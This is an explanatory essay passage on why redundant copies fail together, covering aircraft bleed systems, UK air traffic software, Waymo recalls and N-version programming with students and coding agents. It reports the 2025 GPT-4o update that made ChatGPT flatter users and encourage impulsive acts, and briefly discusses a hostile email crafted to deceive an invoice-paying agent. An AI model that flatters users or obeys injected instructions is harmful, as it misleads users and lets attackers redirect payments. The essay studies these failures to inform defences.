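The system had processed more than 15 million flight plans since 2018 without this failure. If each computer failed on roughly one plan in 15 million, and the failures were independent, both would fail on the same plan about once in 225 trillion plans. But the first plan to stop the main computer in this way also stopped the backup. This shows that a long record of success for one computer is poor evidence about the pair, although one case cannot establish a rate.

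The repairs also addressed the shared input and the shared defect. Airport Technology reports that NATS added filters to keep out similar flight plans and asked the manufacturer to change the software permanently. Cutting the connection between the main computer and its backup would not have helped, because both had the same defect and received the same input.

### Separate conversations and separate cars

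On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update made the model noticeably more eager to please. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

One person's conversation with ChatGPT normally has no connection to a stranger's. The same sycophantic behaviour could still appear in both, because one round of training had changed the model they shared. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, though this figure does not measure how many encountered the problem. OpenAI's automated tests and a small user trial had given good results. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but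 no test before release specifically measured sycophancy.

The OpenAI update is a weaker example than Ariane or the flight plan, because it made a kind of bad answer more common but probably left many conversations unaffected. Shared software also made the repair easier, since OpenAI could restore an earlier version for everyone without correcting each conversation separately.

Waymo's driverless taxis are physically separate but run shared software. In 2026 they repeatedly drove into closed freeway lanes. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed with the US road safety regulator, lists six events in Phoenix, one on 11 April and five on 19 April. In these events, cars passed signs for closed ramps and entered construction zones. On 18 May, seven more cars drove between cones into lanes under construction in the San Francisco Bay Area.

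Waymo said that in the May events the software may have failed to recognise the construction zone or given too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway. It estimated that all 3,871 recalled vehicles had the defect. Only a small fraction had driven into a closure, because a car can carry the defect for months without meeting the conditions that trigger it. Five events happened on one day in Phoenix and seven on one day in the Bay Area, and this clustering fits a shared trigger better than worn parts.

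By 29 June, Waymo had updated every car capable of driving without a human. But *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight more incidents between 1 October and 6 November and another three on 9 November. With the spring events, that makes at least 24 reported entries. The autumn incidents probably include three cars that entered a construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame on 5 November (Associated Press, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, 2026).

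Waymo changed the software again on 6 November to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes. Wilkins (2026) points out in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* that the three entries on 9 November came after that change. It is unclear whether the spring and autumn events had exactly the same defect, but neither repair was enough.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, calling their operation there "an imminent hazard to public safety". It said the cars had repeatedly entered zones where people were working. ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026) adds that, according to the department, the Burlingame incident happened despite earlier restrictions and corrective actions.

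Waymo replied that the recent incidents had caused no injuries or collisions, and it temporarily restricted freeway driving in its other markets too. It then recalled 4,488 vehicles. It was still working on a remedy for the closed-lane problem when it announced the recall, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

Rivers notes Waymo's claim that its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. That could be true even if all the cars mishandle the same rare closure. But the 24 entries alone do not show how likely a car is to fail at such a closure. To estimate that, an analyst would also need to know how many Waymo cars reached the same closures and stayed out.

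### What a small shared cause does to the arithmetic

Engineers often estimate the effect of shared causes with the beta factor, which Fleming introduced in 1975 for nuclear safety systems. Beta (β) is the share of a channel's failures that come from a cause common to all the channels. If each of two channels fails with probability p, then approximately

P(both fail) = βp + ((1 − β)p)².

The first term covers shared causes, which disable both channels at once. The second covers two separate failures that happen to coincide.

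Suppose again that each bleed channel fails once in 10,000 flights, and that β is 5%. The first term is 0.05 × 0.0001, or 5 in a million. The second is about 9 in a billion, which is small enough to ignore. Both channels therefore fail together about 5 times in a million flights. That is roughly 500 times the rate of one in 100 million expected if the channels failed independently, even though 95% of each channel's failures are independent of the other channel.

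Adding more copies hardly helps if the shared cause disables every channel. With a third channel, the chance of total failure on a flight stays at about 5 in a million, compared with 1 in a trillion if the three channels failed independently.

Making each channel more reliable also helps less than simple multiplication suggests. Halving each channel's failure rate divides the joint rate by four if the channels are independent, but only by about two if β stays at 5%. Removing shared causes is the surest way to reduce the joint rate by a large amount.

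The 5% is illustrative and was not measured on any aircraft's bleed system. Beta also doesn't show why failures are shared. When identical programs receive identical inputs, a defect that depends only on the input makes them all fail together, so its beta is 100%. If such defects cause one in twenty of a computer's failures and the rest are independent hardware faults, the overall beta is 5%.

### Why independent programmers do not produce independent failures

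Eckhardt and Lee showed in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Multiversion Software Subject to Coincident Errors* (1985) that the obvious remedy, having two teams write the software separately, can still produce programs that fail together, even if the teams never speak to each other.

Eckhardt and Lee start with all the programs that competent teams might write for the same task. They define θ(x) as the fraction of those programs that would fail on input x, so a higher θ(x) means a more difficult input. An ordinary flight plan might have a θ close to zero, while a plan with two places called DVL might have a much higher θ.

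Now pick two programs at random and give both the same input. Because the teams worked independently, the chance that both fail on that input is θ(x) × θ(x). The chance that both fail in normal use is the average of θ² over all the inputs they receive. By the definition of variance,

P(both fail) = (mean of θ)² + variance of θ.

The mean of θ is the average failure rate of one program, so its square is the probability that both programs would fail if their failures were independent. The variance of θ is the amount added to that probability because some inputs are harder than others, and it can never be negative. The two programs fail independently only if every input is equally difficult.

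Suppose two programs each fail half the time on the same 2% of inputs and never on the rest. Each program then fails on 1% of inputs overall. Both fail on a quarter of the difficult inputs, or 0.5% of all inputs. If their failures were independent across all inputs, both would fail on only 0.01%, so the true figure is 50 times as high.

If the first program fails, the input must be one of the difficult ones, so the second program's chance of failing rises from 1% to 50%.

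Identical copies are the extreme case. If a program is deterministic, the same input in the same state always produces the same result, so each input causes either every copy to fail or none of them. The table compares three ways an average failure rate of 1% can arise.

| Where failures occur | One fails | Both fail | Chance the second fails if the first has |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% chance on every input | 1% | 0.01% | 1% |
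| 50% chance on 2% of inputs | 1% | 0.5% | 50% |
| Certain failure on 1% of inputs | 1% | 1% | 100% |

Testing each program separately would give a 1% failure rate in every row. To tell the rows apart, engineers must give both programs the same inputs and count how often they fail together.

The result is an average over pairs of programs, and a particular pair may do better or worse. It also assumes that both teams draw from the same pool of possible programs, which may not hold if one team must use a very different method. The model is still useful here because it requires only that some inputs be harder than others, even if the programmers are careful and neither team copies the other.

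### Why aviation gives software a level

Aircraft engineers assign failure rates to valves and circuits, but not normally to software. Instead, they give software a development assurance level, which determines how rigorously the manufacturer must develop and check it. The main standard is DO-178C (2011), from the US standards body RTCA.

The software's level depends on the worst effect an error in it could have. Software is Level A if an error could contribute to a catastrophic failure, Level B if the effect could be hazardous, Level C if it could be major, Level D if it could be minor, and Level E if an error would not affect safety. Level A has 71 objectives and Level D has 26. Among other things, Level A testing must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself.

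Software does have a failure rate in one sense, because its inputs vary from flight to flight. The mean of θ in Eckhardt and Lee's model is such a rate, but it is hard to measure at the level aviation needs. For catastrophic failures, a test would have to last about a billion hours, or 114,000 years. Even 1,000 computers testing continuously would take 114 years, and the test would be valid only if its inputs matched those of real flights. Butler and Finelli made this argument in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993).

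A manufacturer cannot avoid impractically long tests by multiplying the failure rates of two programs. Two programs each tested to one failure in 100,000 hours would reach a combined rate of one in ten billion only if they fail independently, and showing independence at such low rates would itself take an impractically long test.

SAE International's guidance on aircraft systems, ARP4754B (2023), can allow a lower assurance level for parts of a redundant system if the manufacturer developed those parts independently of each other. Two identical copies do not qualify, because one development error would appear in both.

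Meeting all 71 objectives for an assurance level makes errors less likely, but it does not show that a program fails less than once in a billion hours. The assurance also depends on correct requirements. Ariane's engineers had left the new trajectory out of the specification, so checking the code against that specification could not have revealed the mismatch.

AI agents are easier to measure in one respect, because they fail much more often. If an agent gets one task in 100 wrong, a few thousand realistic tasks will give a reasonable estimate of its failure rate. Engineers can run two agents on the same tasks and count how often both fail, so they have little reason to assume that the failures are independent.

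### When a second copy does help

Defenders of replicas have good evidence that a second copy can survive a software fault. Gray worked at Tandem, whose computers were designed to keep running through failures. They often ran a program as a pair, with a backup that could continue from the last saved state if the main copy stopped. In *Why Do Computers Stop and What Can Be Done About It?* (1985), Gray argued that these pairs could survive most software faults left in well-tested systems, even though both copies ran the same code.

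Gray distinguished two kinds of software defect. A "Bohrbug" causes the same failure every time the program receives the same input. A "Heisenbug" causes failures only under temporary conditions, such as two operations finishing in an unusual order or memory being nearly full, and these failures often disappear when someone tries again. Gray examined 132 software faults recorded by a printing program on several dozen systems and found only one Bohrbug.

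This result comes from only one program, at a company that tested its software heavily. Testing catches repeatable defects more easily than transient ones, so it had probably removed most of the Bohrbugs before customers received the program.

Gray's result is consistent with the argument about identical copies, because a program's behaviour depends on its memory and timing as well as on the message it receives. The backup in a Tandem pair starts at a different moment with a different set of waiting operations, and it may succeed if one of those differences matters. On Ariane, both units were measuring the same flight, and in the UK system both computers read the same flight plan. Neither failure depended on conditions that differed between the main unit and its backup.

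Replicas also protect well against many hardware faults. If a power supply burns out or radiation changes a value in one computer's memory, an identical computer elsewhere can carry on. Ariane's second unit would have helped in such a case.

Copies of a language model can differ more than copies of an ordinary program. Each copy has its own context, which may include different instructions, documents and earlier messages. The software that runs the model also usually picks each word partly at random, a process called sampling, so two copies that receive the same text can give different answers.

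Eckhardt and Lee's formula can also describe this if θ(x) is the chance that one copy fails on a given task. If the copies have the same context and make their random choices independently, the chance that both fail on that task is θ(x) squared. If a model misreads a particular invoice half the time (the middle row of the table), a second attempt has an even chance of being right. If it misreads that invoice every time, a second attempt adds nothing. Sampling therefore helps much more with errors that the model makes occasionally than with errors it makes consistently.

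Different contexts can do more to prevent shared failures. The inbox agent and the payments agent may run on the same model, but only the inbox agent reads the stranger's email. If the hostile instruction never reaches the payments agent, their shared weakness to such instructions does not matter. The GPT-4o update shows the limit of this defence. Millions of conversations had different contexts and separate sampling, yet the change in training still affected the model's behaviour in many of them.

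Attackers make joint failure more likely because they choose the input. The average of θ over ordinary invoices is a poor guide to θ for an email that someone has written and tested to deceive this model. If the email deceives one copy 90% of the time and two copies read it with independent sampling, it deceives both 81% of the time. A company that has a second copy approve the first copy's decisions would stop fewer than one in five of these attacks.

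For the misread invoice, the company could have a second copy read the scan and compare the amounts. This inexpensive check would catch some mistakes, but agreement between the copies would be weak evidence that the amount is correct. A different model or a separately written program might catch more, depending on how often it fails on the same invoices as the first copy.

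## The case for building each channel differently

Checking the invoice with a different model or a separately written program is an example of design diversity, which means building channels differently so that they are less likely to share defects. In software, one form of it is N-version programming, which the computer scientists Chen and Avizienis proposed in 1978. Several teams write programs for one specification without consulting each other. All the programs then run on every input, and a piece of software called the voter takes the majority answer. Suppose each of three programs fails on a share p of inputs. If their failures are independent, the share on which at least two fail is

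3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 3p² − 2p³.

If p is one in 1,000, the vote fails about three times in a million.

With only two programs there is no majority, but the system can stop when they disagree. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) describes this design in the slat and flap control system of the Airbus A310. Two different programs run on different microprocessors, and the control system disconnects if their outputs differ by too much for a set time. The crew can land safely without it. On Swedish railways near Gothenburg, the signals turn red if two programs disagree.

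Stopping gives better protection than voting, because it fails only when both programs are wrong. Bishop (1995) estimates in *Review of Software Design Diversity* that the risk is up to three times lower than with a vote among three programs. But stopping has to be safe. A supplier's payment can wait for an employee to check it, whereas an airliner's main flight controls have to keep working.

### How Airbus and Boeing made their computers dissimilar

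Airbus applied design diversity to the main flight controls of the A320. Its five flight control computers are dissimilar and run four different software packages, according to the trade magazine Military Embedded Systems. A programming mistake in one package won't necessarily appear in the others.

Boeing varied the hardware of the 777's flight computers much more than the software. Flight International describes three primary flight computers of the same design, each containing three "lanes" with different microprocessors, data interfaces and power supplies. All the lanes perform identical calculations. If one fails, only that lane shuts down, and the aircraft can keep flying indefinitely with one of its nine lanes out.

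Garlington (1996), a Lockheed engineer writing in a newsgroup, recalled that the lanes ran the same source code, which three different compilers had translated into instructions for three processors. This protects against a defect in one processor or one compiler, but a mistake in the source code would reach all nine lanes.

Boeing seems to have planned more diversity at first. In the same discussion, Ward (1996) recalled a magazine article about three teams writing the software in three languages, Ada, C and PL/M. After 18 months, the C and PL/M teams stopped and became testers on the Ada project. According to the article, this was because experts needed to work together, but Ward did not believe that explanation. Both posts rely on memory, so they are weak evidence about Boeing's motives. If they are right, Boeing decided that its programmers would do more good looking for mistakes in one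 program than writing two more.

### Twenty-seven programs for one problem

Knight and Leveson designed an experiment to test whether separately written programs fail independently. They asked 27 students at two American universities to separately write the same Pascal program, the decision-making part of a simplified anti-missile system. The program received up to 100 radar points, checked fifteen conditions (such as whether certain points would fit inside a circle of a given radius) and decided whether to launch an interceptor.

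The students could consult any reference book but could not discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests. The sets differed so that testing would not remove the same mistake from every program. The 27 programs then ran on the same million random inputs. Knight and Leveson counted a failure whenever a program crashed or any of its 241 outputs differed from those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

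Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of those inputs. Independent failures would have produced only about 127 inputs on which two or more programs failed, according to *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), a blog post that compares this experiment with a recent repetition. Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99% confidence level, a result consistent with Eckhardt and Lee's model, which predicts correlated failures when some inputs are harder than others.

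Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. Four students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not when a computer rounds the numbers. More than one student forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as zero. One of the resulting programs failed on 231 inputs and another on 37, all of which were among the 231. All the common faults that Knight and Leveson had analysed appeared at both universities, so contact between classmates is a poor explanation.

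Avizienis and several former students objected that the programmers had followed no disciplined method and that the testing was inadequate. Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that their programs failed less often than those in the critics' own experiments, at least where the critics had published failure rates. The critics had not tested whether their programs failed independently. A NASA-led group later ran that test on 20 programs, using a development method close to the one the critics recommended, and also rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently.

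Bishop raises a different objection, about the task. Many of the launch conditions are true if any group of radar points meets them, so a program that misjudges one group gives a wrong result only when no other group meets the condition. Such inputs can expose even unrelated mistakes in several programs at once. Bishop estimates that this effect could raise joint failures to ten or a hundred times the rate expected if the programs failed independently, which would make the launch task something of a worst case.

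Voting still helped a great deal. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2000), in *N-version design Versus one Good Version*, calculated the average failure rate across all possible groups of three programs. A majority vote failed on about 37 inputs in a million, compared with 698 for an average single program, a 19-fold improvement. If the programs had failed independently, the vote would have failed on about 1 input in a million.

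### The same experiment with coding agents

Few organisations could afford to write the same program several times, but coding agents (language models equipped to write, run and correct code) have made extra versions cheap. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, June 2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with agents in place of students. It used five agent systems (Cursor, Claude Code, OpenAI Codex, Gemini and OpenCode), with 23 models between them, and three languages (Pascal, Python and Rust). Each of the 69 resulting configurations produced one program from the original specification.

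Forty-eight programs passed the 200 acceptance tests. In the other 21 attempts, 12 agents did not produce the required program, five programs crashed immediately, and four gave wrong answers. The 48 programs that passed were then tested on a million inputs. Of these, 27 never failed, and the worst failed on 10,469.

| | Students, 1986 | Coding agents, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Programs in the million-input test | 27 | 48 |
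| Programs that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Inputs on which two or more failed | 1,255 | 429 |
| Expected if failures were independent | about 127 | about 115 |
| Average failures of one program | 698 | 387 |
| Average failures of a vote of three | 37 | 131 |
| Expected if failures were independent | about 1 | about 0.3 |

The last row is a calculation from the expected numbers of joint failures.

The agents' thirteen Pascal programs had 419 joint failures, when fewer than 3 would be expected if they failed independently. Across all the programs, the 429 joint failures are only 3.7 times the expected 115, compared with a tenfold excess in 1986. The ratio is lower because most of the expected failures would come from one very bad program, which fails so often that it would coincide with others by chance.

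Changing the programming language or the agent system did not remove the overlap in failures. Ron and colleagues compared pairs of programs in which both had failed at least once. Of the 146 pairs written in different languages, 81 failed on exactly the same inputs, as did 87 of the 158 pairs from different agent systems.

Most of this came from one mistake in geometry, mainly in two of the conditions that ask whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. The right method is to find the smallest circle that contains all three points, but many programs used the circumcircle, which passes through all three and can be much larger. For example, the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1) fit inside a circle of radius 5, but their circumcircle has a radius of 13. A program that uses the circumcircle would wrongly conclude that they don't fit inside a circle of radius 6.

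The mistake appeared in all three languages and in programs from several vendors' agents, though no Codex program failed. In a post to a system-safety mailing list, Martyn (2026) recalls Knight and Leveson's explanation that people taught in much the same way make the same oversights, and suggests that language models may have a similar weakness. That is plausible, since models from different companies are trained on overlapping text, but the experiment did not test it.

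### Which failures the vote removed

Ron and colleagues also formed every group of three from the 48 programs, 17,296 groups, and took a majority vote in each. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. In 11,844 groups, or 68%, the vote never failed. They call this the strongest evidence so far that N-version programming with coding agents is useful.

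The other 5,452 groups deserve a closer look. What follows is a calculation from the published totals, and Ron and colleagues do not give this breakdown themselves. Suppose that 18 of the 48 programs fail on the same block of 419 inputs. A group of three then fails on that block if it contains at least two of the 18. There are 153 ways to choose two of them, each with 30 possible partners from outside the 18, and 816 ways to choose three:

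(153 × 30) + 816 = 5,406 groups.

If two other programs share a further 10 failing inputs, every group that contains both will fail too. There are 46 of those, one for each possible third member, which brings the total to exactly 5,452. The average number of failures per group comes to

(5,406 × 419 + 46 × 10) / 17,296 = 130.99,

which is the published average to the last digit. The two blocks also add up to the 429 inputs on which at least two programs failed. The blog post's own counts of joint failures are slightly higher, at 424 to 426 in each language instead of 419, which would change the size of the shared block a little but not the pattern.

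A program picked at random has an 18 in 48 chance, or 37.5%, of containing the shared fault. In a random group of three, the chance that at least two contain it, and so decide the vote, is 31.3%. Voting therefore removed only about a sixth of the failures from the shared fault, but almost all of the others. An average program failed 387 times. About 157 of those failures came from the shared fault, and most of the other 230 came from the one very bad program. Voting reduced the shared failures to about 131 and the others to fewer than 0.1.

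The same arithmetic applies to any shared fault. If a fraction q of a large pool of programs has the fault, a random group of three has a faulty majority with probability q²(3 − 2q). When one program in 20 has the fault, voting cuts the risk from 5% to 0.7%. When half of them have it, voting makes no difference, and above half, voting increases the risk. Adding voters helps slowly, and groups of five from these 48 programs would still have a faulty majority 27% of the time.

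Stopping whenever the programs disagree would have worked far better here than voting. In 4,590 of the 5,406 groups, two faulty programs outvote a correct one, and their disagreement with it would have stopped the system. The error would go undetected only in the 816 groups where all three programs share the fault, which are 4.7% of all groups. The drawback is more interruptions, since every isolated mistake also stops the system. For a company paying invoices, three models that must all agree would probably be better than three models that vote.

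### Twelve models on 224 problems

The launch experiments used one small program, so a broader study is a useful check. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, July 2026) tested twelve models on 224 programming-contest problems in five languages, with three styles of prompt and five samples for each combination. The study discarded the 41% of programs that failed three basic tests, then ran the rest on ordinary inputs and on edge cases, such as the largest input a problem allows.

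The main measure is the improvement from voting as a share of the improvement that independent failures would give. The score was 0.43 with three versions and 0.44 with five, so the extra versions hardly changed it. If independent failures would raise success from 80% to 90%, a score of 0.43 means that voting would raise it only to 84.3%.

The choice of model made the most difference. When all three programs came from one model, the score fell to 0.27. Using a single language reduced it to 0.37, and a single style of prompt to 0.41. The best pair of models, GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash, reached 0.59 with three versions. A company that wants a second model would therefore benefit from measuring which one overlaps least with the first, since a different name is weak evidence of low overlap.

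Overlap also seemed to rise on edge cases, though most of the rise could be due to the larger number of edge-case tests. For each pair of programs, Nogueira and colleagues calculated how many standard deviations the number of shared failures was above what chance would predict. The average was 2.04 on ordinary tests and 3.39 on edge cases. But this score tends to grow with the number of tests, and each problem had ten ordinary tests and about 21 edge cases.

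Nogueira and colleagues read roughly 650 faulty programs from fifteen problems and found that different failures often had the same cause. In one problem, 34 faulty programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most took the same shortcut of using overall quantities, such as the size of a grid, instead of the arrangement of values inside it.

Many of the twelve models were small or old, including Claude 3 Haiku from 2024 and several open models with 7 to 16 billion parameters, so the study is of limited use to a company choosing models at the end of 2026. The stronger models overlapped less with the others, so newer ones might benefit more from voting. But Ron and colleagues included more recent models, such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and one fault still appeared in more than a third of the accepted programs.

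### Several versions or one better one

Hatton argued in 1997 that diversity is worthwhile even when failures overlap. As Littlewood and colleagues explain the argument, a developer with a fixed amount of effort can produce either three programs of ordinary quality or one excellent program. Hatton concluded that three ordinary programs with a vote would be more reliable than the excellent one, and that their advantage would grow as the required reliability rose. The 19-fold gain among the students' programs supports the first conclusion.

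Littlewood and colleagues doubted the second part. They removed the worst of the students' programs one at a time to imitate a better development process. The advantage of voting fell from 19-fold to 7-fold after four removals, then rose to 47-fold after nine. In the NASA experiment, voting gave a 64-fold improvement when single programs failed on about six inputs in 1,000, but only a 2-fold one when they failed on about four in 100,000. Neither experiment was designed to answer this question, as Littlewood and colleagues admit, but together they show that we can't assume the gain will grow as programs become more reliable.

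The 2026 results fit the less encouraging pattern. The agents' programs were better on average than the students', but the gain from voting was only 3-fold, compared with 19-fold for the students' programs. One likely reason is that isolated slips are the easiest mistakes to eliminate, so a better process leaves a higher proportion of shared misunderstandings, which voting does little to correct.

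Other critics compare voting with other ways to spend the same money. According to the blog post *N-Version Programming... For the nth Time* (2009), Lui Sha concluded in 2001 that one reliable program is almost always the better investment. Knight and Leveson complained in their reply that almost none of the university experiments had compared N-version programming with alternatives such as more thorough testing. Coding agents make extra versions cheaper, but they change this comparison less than one might expect because they can also write tests and review code, which makes it cheaper to improve a single version.

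The 2026 studies contain good evidence for using a single version. The strongest pair of models in Nogueira and colleagues' study reached a reliability of 0.97, while GPT-OSS alone reached 0.98. In the launch experiment, none of Codex's eleven accepted programs failed, so a developer who had happened to choose Codex would have gained nothing from voting.

This is hard to know in advance. A program with the circumcircle fault fails on 419 inputs in a million, so it has about a 92% chance of passing 200 random tests. A developer who had run only those tests would have seen no difference between the faulty programs and the perfect ones. Hatton's argument is strongest for that developer, because a vote at least protects against picking the one terrible program. A developer with a large set of realistic cases and known answers can find the best version and may need the others only to reveal disagreements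 worth investigating.

### Different methods have different hard cases

Most of these experiments varied who wrote the program, or in which language, but gave everyone the same problem to solve in whatever way came naturally. Engineers can also require different methods. Bishop describes a refinement of Eckhardt and Lee's model, by Littlewood and Miller, in which each method has its own pattern of difficulty. If θ_A(x) and θ_B(x) are the chances that programs written by methods A and B fail on input x, then

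P(both fail) = (mean of θ_A) × (mean of θ_B) + covariance of θ_A and θ_B.

The covariance is positive if the same inputs are hard for both methods. It is negative if inputs that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other, in which case the two programs fail together less often than independent programs would.

In a project on nuclear reactor protection, researchers switched individual faults on and off in separately written programs and measured how often pairs of faults caused failures together. Some pairs did so far less often than chance would predict, because one program's fault could only produce a wrong 1 and the other's only a wrong 0, so at least one of the two programs was always right.

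Two models that read the company's invoices are likely to have trouble with the same scans. A program that compares the amount with the purchase order does not read the scan, so a smudge does not affect its check. It will have its own hard cases, such as a partial delivery or an order that someone entered wrongly, but there is little reason to expect those to coincide with blurred invoices. Nuclear plants use the same idea. Bishop's examples are concrete containment, shutdown rods and borated water, which protect against an accident in physically different ways.

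### One specification for every version

Voting compares programs with each other, so it can only catch mistakes that some of them avoid. If the specification is wrong for certain inputs, every program that follows it gives the same wrong answer. In Eckhardt and Lee's model, θ(x), the probability that a randomly chosen program fails on input x, is close to one for those inputs. A second team working on Ariane 5's guidance software would have received the same specification, which left out the new rocket's trajectory.

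Faults in specifications also tend to outlast other faults. Bishop reports a German experiment in which three teams wrote reactor-protection software. Only 12 of the 104 faults they found came from the specification, but 10 of the 18 that remained after acceptance testing did. In the later project with teams in England, Norway and Finland, testing exposed seven faults in the finished programs, all caused by omissions and ambiguities in the requirements. Two of these faults were common to two programs.

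The specification's role in the launch experiments is less clear. Knight and Leveson had revised theirs after an earlier trial exposed ambiguities, and they did not think it had caused the common faults they found. Ron and colleagues trace most of their agents' errors to weak points in the same document. One of these does look ambiguous, because it allows two ways of measuring an angle that give different answers after rounding. The circumcircle mistake is harder to blame on the specification, since there is only one correct answer to whether the points fit inside a circle of that size.

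Neither experiment could have revealed a specification that was clear but wrong, because both measured success against a reference program for the same requirements. A program that perfectly implemented a bad requirement would have counted as correct. The measured overlap therefore leaves out shared failures caused by bad requirements, and the true overlap for a system in use may be higher.

Writing several specifications can help, but Bishop warns that they may not be equivalent, in which case correct programs will give different outputs. The voter also makes the versions more alike, because it needs comparable outputs at the same moments. Knight and Leveson, in their reply, criticise a University of California experiment whose 64-page specification laid down algorithms and intermediate results so that the voter could check them, which left the teams less room to differ. Giving every team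 a single, carefully maintained specification has worked better in at least one case. In an experiment Bishop describes, the coordinators sent every correction to all the teams and checked that they had applied it, and no specification faults remained after acceptance testing.

Cheap coding agents make the specification more important. In *N-version programming moves the goal posts*, Jones (2026) discusses a project that produced five programs from one 23,000-line specification, and remarks that the question of correctness has moved from the code to the specification. For the company's agents, the specification may be a single sentence, such as "pay the amount on the invoice". If a supplier bills for 100 chairs and delivers 80, models from three vendors can all read the invoice correctly, agree on the amount and pay for 20 chairs that never arrived.

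## Have real bleed channels failed independently?

The two bleed channels on an airliner are more like two copies of one program than two programs by separate teams, because they usually have parts of the same design and always fly through the same air. Investigators have studied several flights on which both channels shut down. On some, both sides had the same defect and met the conditions that triggered it. On others, one channel shut down and the extra load made the other overheat.

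### Ice in the pressure sensors

In December 2010, two Finnair Airbus A330s each lost both engine bleed systems over Russia on the way to Helsinki. The first, on 11 December, was flying from Osaka with three pilots and no passengers. The second, on 22 December, was carrying 286 passengers from Krabi in Thailand. Finland's Safety Investigation Authority examined both flights in *A330 Jetliners' Engine Bleed Air System Failures* (2012).

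On the first flight, the outside air temperature stayed below −60 °C for about two and a half hours and fell to −77 °C, one degree above the lowest temperature at which the A330 may fly. It then rose by 17 °C in about half an hour. At 10:34 the monitoring computer shut down the right engine's bleed because of high pressure, and three minutes later the left engine's bleed shut down in the same way.

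The pressure in the ducts was not high. Each engine has a pressure transducer, a sensor that turns pressure into a voltage, just after the regulating valve. When the channels shut down, these sensors read 63 psi on the right and 64 psi on the left. A second sensor on each engine, before the valve, correctly read 37 psi on the right and 36 psi on the left.

Frozen moisture had caused the false readings. Inside the sensor, air presses on a thin metal membrane, and silicone oil behind the membrane passes the pressure to the sensing element. A protective grid sits 0.17 mm in front of the membrane. Moisture had collected in this gap and frozen, which held the membrane in place. When the sensor warmed slightly, the oil had no room to expand, so the pressure inside the sensor rose while the pressure in the duct stayed the same.

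The computer closes the regulating valve if the reading stays above 60 psi for 15 seconds. This rule protects the ducts and packs from a real surge. Here it shut down two channels that were delivering usable air, so a protective function caused the loss, as one had on Ariane 5.

The evidence is strongest for the first aircraft. The sensors' manufacturer tested the aircraft's four transducers and found water in three. The fourth, an older design, was dry. As one of the wet transducers warmed from −55 °C, it gave a false reading above 60 psi for long enough to trigger a shutdown, then returned to normal when the ice melted. All three wet transducers worked properly after being dried in an oven.

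The manufacturer received only one sensor from the second aircraft, and Finnair's workshop had already damaged it by wiring it wrongly during a test. Technicians had found moisture in the left engine's sensors, but the right engine's were dry. Ice is still the best explanation, because the recorded readings on both sides climbed to about 230 psi, far beyond what the system can produce in flight.

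### Why the isolation valve made no difference

The flight data for the first aircraft show no movement of the isolation valve, which is normally shut. On the second, the valve opened half a minute after the left channel failed and was still open when the right channel failed twelve minutes later. Each sensor had frozen separately in its own engine's pylon, so the fault did not travel through the duct and the valve's position did not matter.

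The computers could not detect the false readings because they did not compare the two sensors in flight. Finland's Safety Investigation Authority thought such a comparison would probably have prevented both losses. The BEA, France's air accident investigator, objected that comparing two sensors cannot show which one is right.

The BEA has a point, because a regulating valve can lower the pressure but not raise it, so readings of 37 psi before the valve and 63 psi after it cannot both be correct. A computer could work out that one sensor was wrong, but not whether the high reading was false or the low reading had missed a real surge. The two sensors also had the same design on most of the engines involved, and on the first aircraft's right engine both contained water.

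The overpressure valve was a better check because it works by air pressure alone, without electronics. It closes at 75 to 85 psi. After the first incident, Finnair told its pilots that this valve would have closed if the pressure had really been as high as the display showed.

Flights in ordinary weather would have given little warning of the defect. In June 2010, Airbus measured the temperature in an A330's engine pylon during a cruise of about four and a half hours in outside air of −50 to −60 °C, and the pylon cooled only to about 0 °C. No more than about 1% of winter weather-balloon measurements over Finland have been colder than −70 °C. In Eckhardt and Lee's terms, extreme cold was a difficult input, and both channels were always exposed to it at the same time.

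The cold did not always disable both channels. A third Finnair A330 flew through nearly the same place an hour after the first and lost only one. On 29 December 2010, an EVA Air A330 flying from Bangkok to Vienna lost both, 26 minutes apart. Frozen transducers were again the cause, according to the Taiwanese Aviation Safety Council's *EVA AIR Flight BR 61 Loss of Both Bleed Air Systems* (2010). Identical sensors probably held different amounts of water and warmed at different speeds, which would explain why the crews that lost both channels had 3 to 26 minutes between failures. Ariane's two units, by contrast, failed almost together.

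### One channel carrying the load of two

Jolivet and colleagues report a different cause on the A320, where overheating accounts for the overwhelming majority of cases in which the second channel also fails.

When one engine supplies both sides through the open isolation valve, more hot air passes through its precooler, so the fan air valve has to let in more cooling air. The fan air valve may not open far enough if it or its thermostat is worn or dirty. According to the Swiss Transportation Safety Investigation Board's *Final Report No. 2257*, the channel shuts itself down if the air leaving the precooler stays above 257 °C for 60 seconds.

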